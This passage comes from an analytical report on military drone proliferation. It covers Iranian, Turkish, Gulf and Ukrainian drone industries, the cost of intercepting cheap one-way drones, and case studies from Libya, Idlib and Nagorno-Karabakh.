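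No single firm dominates in Iran as Baykar does in Turkey. Shahed works for the IRGC, HESA and Qods Aviation work for the defence ministry, and several branches of the armed forces have research bodies that develop their own drones. This duplicates effort, but it makes the industry harder to destroy in a single attack. A raid in February 2022, which many attributed to Israel, destroyed hundreds of Iranian drones. Analysts often say that Iran also assembles its drones in many small workshops. This is plausible for such a simple aircraft, but there is better evidence that the industry is spread across organisations than across sites.

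Iran has also passed on its methods, with uneven results. IISS notes that Russia learned to make the Shahed-136, while the Houthis, the movement that controls much of Yemen, managed to make only simpler models such as the Sammad. Both had Iranian help, but Russia already had an aircraft industry, and even cheap drones require some industrial capacity to build.

### The Gulf states

EDGE, the UAE's state-owned arms group, already makes loitering munitions and other small systems. Its larger drones have taken longer. EDGE showed a mock-up of the Reach-S, an aircraft the size of the TB2, in November 2021 and began flight tests in 2023. The UAE ordered 100 that year. In 2025 EDGE's chairman announced that another new model, the Jeer, would replace them because it costs $499,000, compared with $1.1 million for the Reach-S. If EDGE can sell the Jeer at that price, it will cost less than a tenth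 of Shephard's estimate for a TB2, though it flies for 16 hours rather than 24 and carries 100 kg. The Jeer does not yet have a service record.

The gap is wider for jets. EDGE unveiled the Jeniah, a four-tonne combat drone, in February 2023 and expected to develop it in four years. By 2025 only a small demonstrator had flown, and the full-size aircraft was not due to fly until 2028 or 2029. Baykar first flew the Kızılelma 17 months after the first images of it appeared.

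Saudi Arabia has spread its effort more thinly. IISS describes projects at state companies, private firms and university centres, with technology from Belarus, China, Germany, Turkey and the United States. A 2017 agreement to build a Chinese drone factory there seems to have come to nothing. A government research centre unveiled the Saqr surveillance drone the same year, but apparently none of its three versions has entered service. INTRA, a private company, did better with the Samoom, which it designed after operating Turkish Karayel drones for the Saudi military, including over Yemen. Even so, a Brazilian firm helped with the design, a South African one helped with the camera mount and a Belgian one supplied the engines. INTRA opened a factory in November 2025 that it says can build 120 aircraft a year, but Saudi Arabia had not announced an order for the Samoom.

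Saudi Arabia and the UAE kept buying foreign drones while they waited for local ones, so a delay did not leave their air forces without drones, whereas a delay in Iran would have. Engineers who start again with each new supplier also have little chance to improve a design of their own.

### Ukraine

Ukraine took a third route, in which volunteers and small firms adapted commercial drones for the front. Chen (2026), in *Exploring military UAV innovation strategies*, calls this a civilian-driven model and compares it with the American one, in which the state sets the requirements. Chen proposes that the civilian model can be better in a long war of attrition, because makers can change a design faster than the enemy can adapt to it. The same speed makes each advantage short-lived, and Chen leaves open whether any country could copy the model in peacetime. American procurement rules slow the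 process, but Chen credits them with preventing corruption.

Ukraine is acquiring drones on a different scale from Turkey. In March 2025 its defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones that year, three times as many as in 2024. Turkey's chief of staff hopes to reach a similar total, 5 million, in five years. The comparison slightly overstates Ukraine's lead, since Turkey's total may include larger aircraft. But an FPV drone lasts only one flight, so a country has to produce huge numbers of them for them to matter.

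Russian attacks give small producers an advantage, because a network of workshops has no single target as valuable as a large plant. Russian forces struck the plant in Ukraine where Baykar planned to build drones with a local partner. According to Eralp, the company has promised to rebuild it. Ukraine also had advantages of its own. It had engineers and an aerospace industry that already supplied parts for Turkish drones, and its allies helped to pay for the war.

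### The argument that drones would not spread

In 2016, before the TB2 was famous, the political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli argued in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* that very few states would manage to produce or adopt military drones. They described two barriers. The first is industrial, because advanced weapons require laboratories, test sites, factories and experience, and firms cannot easily borrow that experience from other fields. The second is that a drone achieves little without trained people, suitable organisation and supporting infrastructure. They tested the argument on loitering munitions, surveillance drones and unmanned combat aircraft, and found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt them.

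An excerpt, The Diplomat's *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?* (2016), describes the second barrier in more detail. Each Reaper or Global Hawk, both large American drones, needs 300 to 600 skilled people on the ground. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Global Hawk flew 3% of the surveillance missions and helped to find and destroy 40% of Iraq's tanks, but satellites had to carry its images, command centres had to process them and fighter jets had to make the attacks. The Gillis concluded that drone strikes "will not proliferate" and that drones would not redistribute military power. The Diplomat's *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016) also argues that even if many states had the drones and the support, rifle fire and off-the-shelf software could defeat most of the drones.

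The industrial half of the argument has held up well for reusable drones. IISS writes that for many years only China, Israel and the United States offered mature armed surveillance drones, and that Turkey's arrival made the market competitive again. Iran's versions are still inferior, and the Gulf states have spent years trying to build their own. Kreuzer's 2014 forecast used adoption-capacity theory, which holds that who adopts an innovation depends on the money and organisational change it requires. *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare*, his review of that forecast ten years later, reached a compatible result. Strategic drones had indeed spread little, while tactical ones had spread widely as an addition to existing forces.

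The prediction about drone strikes failed, as Ethiopia, Azerbaijan and many other states without anything like American infrastructure have carried them out with the TB2. The Gillis had used the Reaper and the Global Hawk as their standard. A TB2 crew works by radio from a truck, so the buyer needs no satellites and far fewer people, and Baykar sells the ground stations and training with the aircraft. Most states that carry out drone strikes never had to overcome the industrial barrier, because Turkey had done it for them. A weaker form of the argument, which Calcara and colleagues (including both Gillis) made in 2022, still holds, namely that drones need expensive support against good air defences.

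The industrial prediction failed more clearly for one-way drones. The Gillis counted loitering munitions among the weapons that are hard to make, which is true of the Harpy. Iran avoided much of that difficulty with the Shahed-136 by giving up the Harpy's ability to hunt for radars. The Shahed-136 also needs less support to operate than a reusable drone. The Gillis were right that simple countermeasures would stop most drones, as Russia's losses over Ukraine show, but they did not foresee that a state might accept losing nine out of ten because the tenth was worth the expense of all ten.

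Their finding about rich countries has held up best. SWCS, the US Army's special warfare school, notes that the army plans in its 2026 budget to buy 294 Switchblade 600s, an American loitering munition, at $170,000 each. The same $50 million would buy about 1,400 Shaheds at $35,000. Kunertova writes that Western forces largely had no dedicated units for small drones before the war in Ukraine. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) counts eight bottlenecks that slow the Pentagon's adoption of autonomous drones.

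The Gillis expected organisational barriers like these to keep the strongest states ahead, but for one-way drones they slowed the United States more than Iran. The Pentagon's quick purchase of LUCAS suggests these barriers are not permanent. The United States could erase much of Iran's lead in numbers by buying such drones in bulk, whereas a Gulf state that decided to build an Akıncı would still need years.

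### Five conditions

Five conditions account for most of the difference between the states that succeeded and those that are still trying.

1. *A need that purchases abroad cannot meet.* Foreign governments refused to sell Iran almost everything and Turkey some of what it wanted. The Gulf states could turn to another seller.
2. *A first design within reach.* Iran and Baykar built something modest that worked and then made it bigger.
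3. *Engineers and suppliers from related industries.* Russia could make the Shahed-136 and the Houthis could not.
4. *Use in war, with a short path from the crews to the designers.* The war can be someone else's: IISS thinks that the Iranian-made Shahed with an image-processing computer had probably been through combat in Ukraine.
5. *Steady orders in large numbers.* Exports provide them for Baykar, and the war provides them for Ukraine.

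Israel is a useful check on this list because its history was not used to compile it. In the early 1970s Egypt covered the Suez Canal with anti-aircraft missiles, and Israel needed live pictures of the other side. It could buy American target drones to use as decoys, but it had to develop its own drones for live video. By the late 1970s it had two small types in service, the Mastiff and the Scout. In 1982 Israeli forces used drones alongside fighters, electronic warfare and artillery to destroy Syria's air defences in Lebanon. The US Navy then bought versions of both types. In the 1990s the Scout's maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, drew on that experience to build the much larger Heron. All five conditions were present. This is a weak test because Israel was already known to have succeeded, but a missing condition would have counted against the list.

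Saudi Arabia is a better test, because the result is not yet known. Under its 2023 contract for Akıncıs, it plans to do up to 70% of the production at home. The state arms company SAMI is building production lines and has sent 300 employees to Baykar for training. The plan should help with the third condition and, if the order for dozens of aircraft goes ahead, with the fifth. INTRA's flights over Yemen partly met the fourth, but INTRA is a different company. The first two conditions are missing. Saudi Arabia is also negotiating for as many as 200 American drones, which IISS warns could take orders away from local producers. The Akıncı is a six-tonne aircraft that SAMI did not design. The most likely outcome is that Saudi Arabia builds a Turkish drone competently and imports less, but still depends on Baykar for the next model.

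## Whether defenders can afford to stop cheap drones

Building drones in bulk helps a middle power only if its opponents cannot keep up. The third premise is that they cannot, because a cheap drone forces the defender to fire something that costs far more. Atlantic Council's *The Iran conflict exposes the new cost curve of war*, published in March 2026, makes a typical comparison, between $2 million defences and the $30,000 drones they fire at. Such comparisons are accurate only for some defenders, depending mostly on what they bought before the war.

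### The balance and the ratio

Political scientists use the broader term "offense-defense balance" for the relation between attack and defence. In 1978 Robert Jervis wrote that the offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He split the balance into two questions. The first is how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its opponent spends on attack. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, a state is better off striking first. States race to arm when attack is cheaper than defence, and a crisis is more likely to end in war when striking first is an advantage.

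Jervis thought that weak states did best when defence had the advantage, because they could then hold off stronger neighbours. The claim about cheap drones is the opposite, that Iran will gain from cheap attack. But cheap drones also expose Iran's own refineries and airfields once its neighbours buy them.

*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a defender has spent $10 billion and an attacker would need to spend $30 billion to take the territory, the balance is 3 and favours the defence. The definition assumes that both sides use their forces about as well as they can, so that one army's incompetence is not mistaken for an effect of the weapons.

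The cost-exchange ratio divides what the defender spends to stop one weapon by what that weapon cost the attacker. It leaves out whether the attacker gains anything, and a defender that spends more than the attacker can still win the war. If an attacker spends $1 billion on drones and a defender with twenty times its budget spends $5 billion stopping them, the attacker has used four times as large a share of its budget.

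Tom Karako, a missile defence specialist at CSIS, also thinks that what a defender can afford matters more than the gap in price, according to The Irish Times' *‘It’s not sustainable’* (2026). He thinks destroying Iran's drones and launchers would make far more difference than the choice of interceptor, because a defender cannot keep intercepting attacks indefinitely.

### The price of an interception

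An interceptor sometimes misses, so its price understates what a defender pays to bring down a drone. If every attempt has the same chance of success, the expected figures are:

*cost per kill = interceptor price ÷ success rate*

*cost-exchange ratio = cost per kill ÷ drone price*

At a success rate of 60%, a defender needs an average of 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, attempts per drone. The table applies the formulas to a $35,000 Shahed. The missile prices come from Horowitz and Kahn. The other figures come from CSIS and are for Ukrainian interceptor drones, which are small, fast aircraft that chase and destroy incoming drones. The missile rows assume that every shot hits, which understates the cost of stopping a drone with missiles.

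| Interceptor | Price | Success rate | Cost per kill | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $4 million | 100% | $4 million | 114 |
| Coyote missile | $125,000 | 100% | $125,000 | 3.6 |
| Interceptor drone, dearer model | $4,000 | 60% | $6,700 | 0.19 |
| Interceptor drone, cheaper model | $2,000 | 60% | $3,300 | 0.10 |

The Patriot is an American missile for stopping aircraft and ballistic missiles. The Coyote, a small American missile made for shooting down drones, costs a thirtieth as much, but still more than the drone it destroys. Ukrainian interceptor drones cost the defender only 10 to 19 cents for each dollar the attacker spends. Horowitz and Kahn write that air defence often costs five to a hundred times more than the attacking drone, but that range leaves out interceptor drones, which Ukraine was already using in large numbers.

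The success rate hardly affects this result, because a $3,000 interceptor would have to fail eleven times out of twelve before a successful interception cost more than the Shahed. The price of the Shahed matters more. If Iran pays only $7,000, the low estimate from Phenomenal World, the cost ratio rises to between 0.5 and 1 for an interceptor drone and to about 570 for a Patriot.

The best-known estimate from the Iran war came three days into it, when Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, estimated that the United Arab Emirates was spending "roughly $20-28" to shoot down drones for every dollar Iran spent on them, as Semafor reported. The often-quoted ratio of 1 to 28 is the upper end of her range. According to Middle East Eye, she priced a Shahed at $20,000 to $50,000 and called the Emirati interception rate of 92% "extraordinary". At $35,000 per Shahed, her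 ratio implies that the UAE spent $700,000 to $980,000 on each drone, which is between the prices of the two missiles.

That is far less than a Patriot costs and about the price of a missile fired from a fighter jet. PIR Center (2026), a Russian research institute, reports that the air-to-air missiles the UAE fires at drones include the Sidewinder, at $500,000 to $800,000, and the longer-range AMRAAM, at $1 million to $1.5 million. The 1 to 28 ratio therefore reflects what a rich air force spent using the weapons it had, not the lowest cost of stopping a Shahed.

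Fighter jets can shoot down drones with ammunition that costs less than the drones. RUSI's *A Decade-Long Struggle to Thwart Iran’s Drones Carries Warnings for the UK* describes how American jets fired small guided rockets at Houthi drones over the Red Sea, while warships used gun shells, which also cost less than the drones. But flying an F-15 for an hour costs tens of thousands of dollars, about as much as a Shahed, and chasing slow drones at low level is dangerous for the pilot.

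### What the ratio leaves out

Defenders fire interceptors to protect whatever the drone would have hit. If a drone that gets through has an 80% chance of hitting its target, a $4 million Patriot that is certain to stop it is worth firing when the target is worth more than $5 million, even though the missile costs 114 times as much as the drone. A refinery unit or a large radar can easily be worth more than that. ORF Middle East describes the UAE's aim as defending both infrastructure and the public confidence on which a globally connected economy depends.

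This reasoning only works while missiles are plentiful. If the Patriot is one of the last few, firing it at a drone may leave nothing to stop a ballistic missile the next day. The Patriot's price then matters less than the damage the ballistic missile would do.

An interceptor's price also leaves out the equipment and people needed to use it, just as a TB2's price leaves out its ground station. According to CSIS, Ukraine's interceptor drones depend on radars and microphones, software that combines their data, specialised units and radio links that survive jamming. The American plan for the Coyote, announced in December 2023, included nearly 300 launchers and 33 radars as well as nearly 7,000 missiles. Crews can also make expensive mistakes in a crowded sky. In the first week of the Iran war, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es after mistaking them for enemy aircraft. Radars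 are targets too, and RUSI includes radars and satellite communications equipment in its count of American losses in the war.

Stockpiles are a harder limit than money, because missiles take time to make. Lockheed Martin made about 600 Patriot interceptors in 2025 and wants to reach 2,000 a year by 2027. Iran sent 689 drones at the UAE alone by 2 March 2026, so firing one Patriot at each would have used up more than a year's production in three days. In August, Reuters' *What is the Patriot missile system and why are supplies depleted worldwide?* (2026) reported that the Iran war had drained American and Gulf arsenals and that some European countries were holding on to their own missiles. In September, the Pentagon still faced critical shortages unless it restocked quickly, according to Watkins's *Why the US needs to rebuild its missile interceptor arsenal* (2026).

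Drones are only partly to blame for the depleted interceptor stocks. *The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause* (Crissy, 2026) describes Pentagon warnings about THAAD as well as Patriot, and THAAD engages only ballistic missiles, far above the height at which a Shahed flies. Elrom Center, a research centre at Tel Aviv University, cites Emirati figures of 537 ballistic missiles and 2,256 drones intercepted before the ceasefire of 8 April. Since the UAE used fighters against many of the drones, Iran's ballistic missiles probably did more than its drones to deplete the stocks.

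In late 2026, Ukraine also had an affordable way to stop drones but was running out of ways to stop ballistic missiles. NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) reports that Ukrainian forces stopped 26 ballistic and hypersonic missiles from September to November, which implies that Russia fired more than 300. In the same months, they stopped about four-fifths of Russia's fastest drones.

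Cheap interceptors help defenders most because they can be produced in large numbers. Ukraine made more than 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025, according to its officials, and by December its forces were receiving about 950 a day. Horowitz and Kahn write that Russia aims to build up to 1,000 Gerans a day. At a 60% success rate, Ukraine would need about 1,670 interceptors a day to stop 1,000 Gerans. Those interceptors would cost between $3 million and $7 million, while the Gerans would cost $35 million.

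Russia has launched far fewer drones than that. Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) gives the total for a whole month. Even if interceptor drones had stopped all of them, Ukraine would have needed about 8,000 at the 60% rate, or less than nine days of deliveries. Ukraine's difficulty is having interceptors and crews in the right place when a raid arrives.

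The United States is further behind. It placed a $5 billion order for the Coyote interceptor in late 2025. If all that money went on missiles at $125,000 each, it would buy 40,000, or one for each drone Russia would make in forty days at the output it hopes to reach.

### Hiding and finding

Cost matters once a defender has found a drone and decided to shoot it down. Calcara and colleagues start their theory earlier, with whether each side can find the other. They draw on the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who argued that armies can use modern firepower to destroy whatever they can see, so they have survived since the First World War by hiding, dispersing and combining their weapons. Calcara and colleagues think air warfare changed in the same way in the 1960s, when radar and guided missiles made it deadly for an aircraft to be detected. Israel, for example, lost fifty aircraft in the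 first three days of the 1973 war with its Arab neighbours.

Since then, both sides have had to hide and find at the same time. A defender's radar must emit signals to detect anything, and those signals reveal its position. An attacking aircraft has no cover, stands out against the empty sky and can survive little damage. Defenders respond by moving their radars, switching them off and linking many sensors together. Attackers jam radars or use decoys to lure crews into switching them on, then destroy them. The theory predicts that drones will give an advantage to the side that is good at both hiding and finding, which will usually be the stronger state because both tasks require trained people and costly equipment.

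A second article by the same team, *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022), examines the claim that small size, slow speed and low altitude protect armed surveillance drones. It finds that each helps only against some defences.

- *Size.* A radar's detection range grows with the fourth root of the strength of the echo. A drone with a tenth of a fighter's echo therefore comes into view at 56% of the distance, not 10%.
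- *Speed.* Radars normally filter out slow objects, but their operators can change the filter.
- *Altitude.* The curve of the earth hides a low aircraft, and raising the radar undoes much of this. The distance to the radar horizon, in kilometres, is roughly *4.1 × (√radar height + √drone height)*, with both heights in metres. A radar 10 metres up can see a drone at 100 metres from about 54 km away. On a 200-metre hill it can see the same drone from about 100 km.

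*Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) reports that Russian early-warning radars can detect an armed surveillance drone up to 126 miles (about 200 km) away, and that missile-guidance radars can track it from 69 miles (about 110 km).

If drones succeed mainly against poor defences, as the theory holds, an outside power can cancel a drone state's advantage by lending the other side air defence systems, jammers and crews. Calcara and colleagues draw this conclusion from Libya, where Turkey did this in 2020 against Chinese-made drones.

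### Numbers instead of stealth

According to the precise-mass argument, an attacker that can afford to lose most of its drones does not need to hide them. War on the Rocks, an American site on military affairs, cites the Houthis, whose attacks in the Red Sea cost shipping companies and the US Navy billions of dollars. The Hoover Institution adds that cheap, accurate weapons increase combat power only if a force can field, replace and adapt them quickly.

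For reusable drones, the two arguments predict much the same result. Under the hider-finder theory, a TB2 should do well against weak defences and badly against good ones. Precise mass doesn't solve this problem, because nobody can afford to lose nine out of ten aircraft that cost $5.4 million each. The war in Ukraine confirmed the prediction within months. A Ukrainian pilot said that TB2s were very useful in the first days, when they stopped columns of armoured vehicles, but "almost useless" once Russia had built up its defences.

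The predictions differ for one-way drones. A basic Shahed flies to coordinates that planners chose before launch, so it does not have to find its target, and it does little to hide. The attacker avoids both hard tasks, while the defender still has to find and hit many small targets at once. The precise-mass argument therefore predicts that some drones will always get through and that stopping the rest will cost the defender more than the attacker spends.

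Calcara and colleagues built their theory for drones above 600 kg, but they have also answered the argument about expendable drones. They accept that it is partly true, and add that even an expendable drone must be good enough to survive, and that improving it makes it more expensive. Defenders also have cheap options, such as guns, jammers and shoulder-fired missiles, and artificial intelligence can improve a defence as much as an attack. This answer implies that defenders will find cheap ways to stop simple drones, and that attackers will then have to buy more expensive ones.

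### Ukraine's defence since 2022

Ukraine had no affordable defence against Shaheds when they first arrived in 2022. According to RUSI, it built a network of acoustic sensors, at first using mobile phones, to detect the sound of the drones' engines. Mobile gun teams then tried to shoot the drones down, some with Maxim machine guns, a nineteenth-century design. Engineers fitted old air-to-air missiles to Soviet ground launchers, and pilots hunted the drones in aircraft ranging from 1970s propeller trainers to F-16s. Interceptor drones came later and became a core part of the defence, which let Ukraine save its Patriots for use against missiles.

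The share of drones that Ukraine stopped fell, recovered and then depended on the type of drone.

| Date | What the figure covers | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 to December 2024 | Shahed-type drones | about 90% |
| December 2025 | Overall interception rate | 80.2% |
| March 2026 | Overall interception rate | 90% |
| 30 September 2026 | Jet-powered Shaheds | 84% |
| 22–28 November 2026 | Jet-powered Shaheds | 77% |
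| 22–28 November 2026 | Other drones, including decoys | 91% |
| 6 December 2026 | Jet-powered Shaheds | 80% |

The first row repeats CSIS's estimate. The figures for December 2025 and March 2026 come from Kossov's *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (2026), which reports that Ukraine's defence ministry credited new air defence systems and improvements to older ones. The September figure is from NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026), the two November figures are from Vivdych's *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (2026), and the latest is from Fenbert's *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (2026). Ukrainian authorities supplied all of these figures, which do not all count the same thing. The September figure includes drones that Ukraine jammed,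 while the November figure for jets covers only those it shot down, so a difference of a few points between them may mean little.

The gap between jets and other drones is too large to explain in that way. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) traces how Russia stepped up its attacks during 2026 with both propeller and jet-powered Shaheds while Ukraine developed its interceptors. By late November jets made up nearly 60% of launches, or 1,126 of just over 1,900 in a week, according to the Ukrainian news digest h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). According to Vivdych's report, Ukraine failed to shoot down 255 jets that week and failed to stop about 70 other drones, so jets were almost four-fifths of the drones that got past the defence.

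Speed explains most of this. A Shahed-136 takes about six and a half minutes to cross 20 km, and a drone that flies twice as fast takes a little over three. Gun teams have less time to aim, and an interceptor drone that is no faster than its target gets only one attempt, from the front. The interceptors also depend on their data links. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reported in October that interruptions to Starlink, the American satellite internet service, were threatening Ukraine's progress against jet-powered drones.

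Russia's switch to jet-powered drones fits the prediction that attackers will have to pay more, because a jet engine costs more than the original's small piston engine. Whether the jet is worth the extra money depends on how many more drones get through. In that November week, about 23% of the jets got past the defence, compared with 9% of the others. At those rates, a jet with the same warhead is the better purchase if it costs less than about two and a half times as much as the propeller version. If the propeller version costs $35,000, the limit is close to $90,000.

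Drones can do a lot of damage even when defenders intercept most of them. Mykhailo Drapatyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, called the 20% of jets that get through "a bloody awful situation for us". At the late November rate of launches, 20% would be about 32 jets a day.

Other countries could have learned from Ukraine sooner. RUSI notes that battle-proven weapons already existed when the Iran war began, but that the United States had not bought enough of them. Horowitz says in Oman Observer's *How Iran’s low-tech drones have cost the US* that countering drones had been a priority for years without "the impetus to scale a solution". In March 2026 the Gulf states' position was in some ways similar to Ukraine's in 2022, though they had far better missiles and much more money.

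They and others have since started to catch up. American forces now use Merops, a low-cost interceptor drone. By August the United States, India and several arms companies were racing to build interceptors for about $5,000 each (Stephen N R, 2026, *Iran war's new defence lesson*). At a 60% success rate, each kill would cost about $8,300, a quarter of the price of a Shahed. The UAE plans to make anti-drone systems at home and develop others with foreign partners.

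Lasers could make each shot almost free, and Israel has used one against Iranian drones. But the lasers that the US Army mounted on vehicles in Iraq around 2023 were unreliable in the dust. A defender also needs many lasers, because each covers only a small area.

### Front lines and cities

The same kinds of drone can help the defender in a ground war and the attacker in a campaign against cities. In a ground war, an army has to move to take territory, which puts its vehicles and supplies in view of the other side's drones. Troops who are dug in need to move less and can hide more easily. This makes each kilometre of advance more expensive, which shifts the offence-defence balance towards defence, as Jervis and as Glaser and Kaufmann define it.

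Cogan and Panda, in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, apply Glaser and Kaufmann's framework to Taiwan and reach a similar conclusion. They argue that drones would raise an invader's losses and disrupt its supplies, but that this advantage depends on buying drones cheaply, factories that can keep producing them, suitable doctrine and an answer to Chinese countermeasures. If China jams Taiwan's drones or destroys the factories, Taiwan loses the advantage.

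A city or an oil plant cannot hide or move, and an attacker who wants only to damage it does not have to hold any ground. A refinery fire would not register on a measure of the cost of taking territory. Calcara and colleagues therefore replace mobility and armour, the usual measures of offensive advantage on land, with two that suit the air: whether an attacker can avoid the defences and whether it can saturate them. Shaheds are poor at avoiding defences but can saturate them, because the attacker chooses where to concentrate its drones and the defender has to be ready everywhere.

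Suppose that a country has 50 sites to protect and its enemy can send 100 Shaheds, costing $3.5 million in total, at any one of them. If interceptor drones cost $3,000 each and succeed 60% of the time, each site needs about 167 of them. Equipping all 50 sites takes roughly 8,300 interceptors and $25 million, not counting radars or crews. By the first night, the defender has spent seven times as much as the attacker, even though each successful interception costs only one-seventh of the price of a Shahed.

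However, the interceptors at the other 49 sites are still there the next day. Each new raid costs the attacker another $3.5 million, while the defender spends about $500,000 replacing the interceptors it fired. By the ninth raid the defender has spent less in total. It can do better if it moves interceptors along the drones' route, which it has time to do because Shaheds fly slowly, and worse if the attacker mixes in cheap decoys.

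Horowitz and Kahn describe Iran's strategy in 2026 as an attempt to outlast its opponents' limited air defences. This strategy makes sense against defenders who rely on Patriots and air-to-air missiles, because each raid leaves them with fewer missiles. But a long campaign costs Iran more than it costs defenders with plenty of interceptor drones, unless Iran can switch to faster drones as Russia did.

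## Turkish drones and who won

Turkish drones flew for the winning side in western Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 and in Ethiopia in 2021. This record is the main evidence for the fourth premise, that drones change the outcomes of wars. But the winners also had artillery, infantry and foreign help, and some might have won without drones.

### Two tests

Drones pass the removal test if the same war would have ended differently without them, which means they contributed to the victory. They pass the replacement test if the war would have ended differently had the army spent the same money on artillery or crewed aircraft instead. Buying drones rather than something else mattered only if the drones pass both tests.

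The replacement has to cost the same as the TB2s, because a rich air force can do almost anything a TB2 can. Twelve TB2s with ground stations, munitions and training cost about $135 million at the price Poland paid. A fighter jet such as the MiG-29 costs tens of millions of dollars (Schwartz, Chin and Bartos, *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse*, 2025). At $30 million each, the same budget would buy four jets and leave little for pilots, hangars or missiles. Each jet would carry many times a TB2's load, but four jets could not watch a road day and night.

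Nobody can rerun a war, so both tests depend on judgement. The most useful evidence comes from wars in which one side kept using the same drones while something else changed.

### Western Libya, 2019–2020

In April 2019 Khalifa Haftar, the commander who controlled eastern Libya, attacked Tripoli, the seat of the UN-recognised government. The United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Russia supported him. Emirati pilots flew Chinese-made Wing Loong drones for Haftar, and the UAE gave him the Pantsir, a Russian-made system that combines guns and short-range missiles. Turkey sent Tripoli twelve TB2s between May and July. Haftar's Pantsirs shot some of them down, and his aircraft could hit others on the runway. Tripoli had only anti-aircraft guns and shoulder-fired missiles against the Wing Loongs. By the end of the year, according to a UN panel of experts (2021), Haftar held the roads into Tripoli and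 had air superiority over most of the country, but could not take the city.

Turkey then kept the same drone but changed almost everything else. After signing a security agreement with Tripoli in November 2019, it stationed frigates off the coast and put Hawk anti-aircraft missiles at the Tripoli and Misrata airports. Its KORAL system jammed Haftar's radars and drones. Turkish officers began planning Tripoli's operations in phases, and Turkey supplied self-propelled guns and rocket launchers with precision munitions. It also brought in Syrian fighters, about 1,000 by January 2020 and about 15,000 by that summer, according to Calcara and colleagues. Tripoli's forces went on the offensive in late March 2020. Drones and guns destroyed Haftar's Pantsirs, artillery and supply convoys, and by early June his army had left western Libya.

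The TB2 failed without this support in 2019 and succeeded with it in 2020, which is good evidence that the support was necessary. This doesn't show whether the drones were necessary too, because Tripoli never had the support without them. The UN panel called the military technology that Turkey introduced "a decisive element" in Haftar's defeat, referring to the whole package.

If Turkey had sent everything except the drones, Tripoli would probably still have survived. The missiles and jammers would have kept Haftar's aircraft away, and the Syrians would have strengthened the ground defence. But without the drones, Haftar's front would probably not have collapsed so quickly, since they found targets for the artillery and attacked his retreating convoys. Turkey could have used its F-16s for this, but that would have risked its pilots and perhaps a direct clash with the UAE. Turkey's drones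 in Libya therefore pass the replacement test mainly for political reasons.

Tripoli won even though it lost 22 of its 24 TB2s between early 2019 and mid-2020, while Haftar lost between a third and a half of his drones. By one account, Haftar's forces destroyed nearly all the TB2s within months of their arrival, but a database kept by the British group Drone Wars dates up to six of the losses to 2019 and sixteen to the first half of 2020. If the database is right, most of the losses came while Tripoli was winning. Turkey's support did not keep the aircraft safe, but Turkey kept replacing them. At Shephard's estimate of $5.4 million per aircraft, 22 TB2s cost about $119 million, which Turkey could afford and Tripoli's other backers did not need to match.

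The success did not extend beyond the west of the country. In May 2020 Russia sent MiG-29 and Su-24 jets, and Russian contractors operated new Pantsirs. The UN panel found that this led to another stand-off.

### Idlib, 2020

Idlib, in north-western Syria, was the last large area that Syrian rebels held, and in early 2020 the Syrian army was retaking it with Russian air support. After an air strike killed more than thirty Turkish soldiers there in late February, Turkey openly attacked the Syrian army with about twenty TB2s and Ankas, a similar Turkish drone. Turkish forces located Syrian soldiers through their mobile phones and jammed Syrian air-defence radars. The drones then attacked targets or sent their coordinates to Turkish artillery. The drones could reach their targets from Turkey within minutes, which left more flying time for the search.

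The Syrians had Russian-made short-range air defences, but the crews were poorly trained and did little to hide them. They still reportedly shot down ten Turkish drones within a few days. Calcara and colleagues report that Turkey's advantage ended abruptly when Syrian units stopped using phones and sent orders on paper. According to *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War* (2022), by the Israeli military analyst Eado Hecht, the Syrians recovered within 24 to 48 hours. They then stopped the rebel attack that the drones were supporting and took back more ground than they had lost.

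A Turkish defence analyst interviewed for Crisis Group's *Türkiye's Growing Drone Exports* said Idlib showed buyers that the TB2 could work even where Russia had air superiority. This is compatible with Hecht's account, because drones can destroy many vehicles without helping anyone hold a town. On 5 March the Turkish and Russian presidents agreed a ceasefire that left the Syrian army with most of its recent gains.

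Without the drones, the result would probably have been similar. Turkey had troops inside Idlib, artillery within range and an air force across the border, and Russia did not want a war with a NATO member. Turkey's intervention as a whole mattered because it preserved the rebel enclave. The rebels who overthrew Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, in December 2024 started their offensive from Idlib.

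### Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020

Nagorno-Karabakh is a mountainous region of Azerbaijan that Armenian forces had held, together with land around it, since the early 1990s. Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September 2020 and won in 44 days. The two countries had spent about the same on defence in 2000, but by 2020 Azerbaijan was using its gas revenue to spend $2.2 billion a year, compared with Armenia's $638 million.

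Besides an unknown number of Turkish TB2s, Azerbaijan had Israeli surveillance drones and about 230 Israeli one-way attack drones: fifty Harops, eighty Orbiter 1Ks and a hundred SkyStrikers. It had also converted about sixty An-2s, Soviet-era light aircraft, to fly without pilots. When Armenian crews switched on their radars to track the An-2s, they gave away their positions, and Azerbaijan attacked them with one-way drones and missiles that home in on radar signals. According to some sources, Turkish commanders oversaw the drone campaign. Turkey also provided jamming equipment and transported Syrian fighters to the front.

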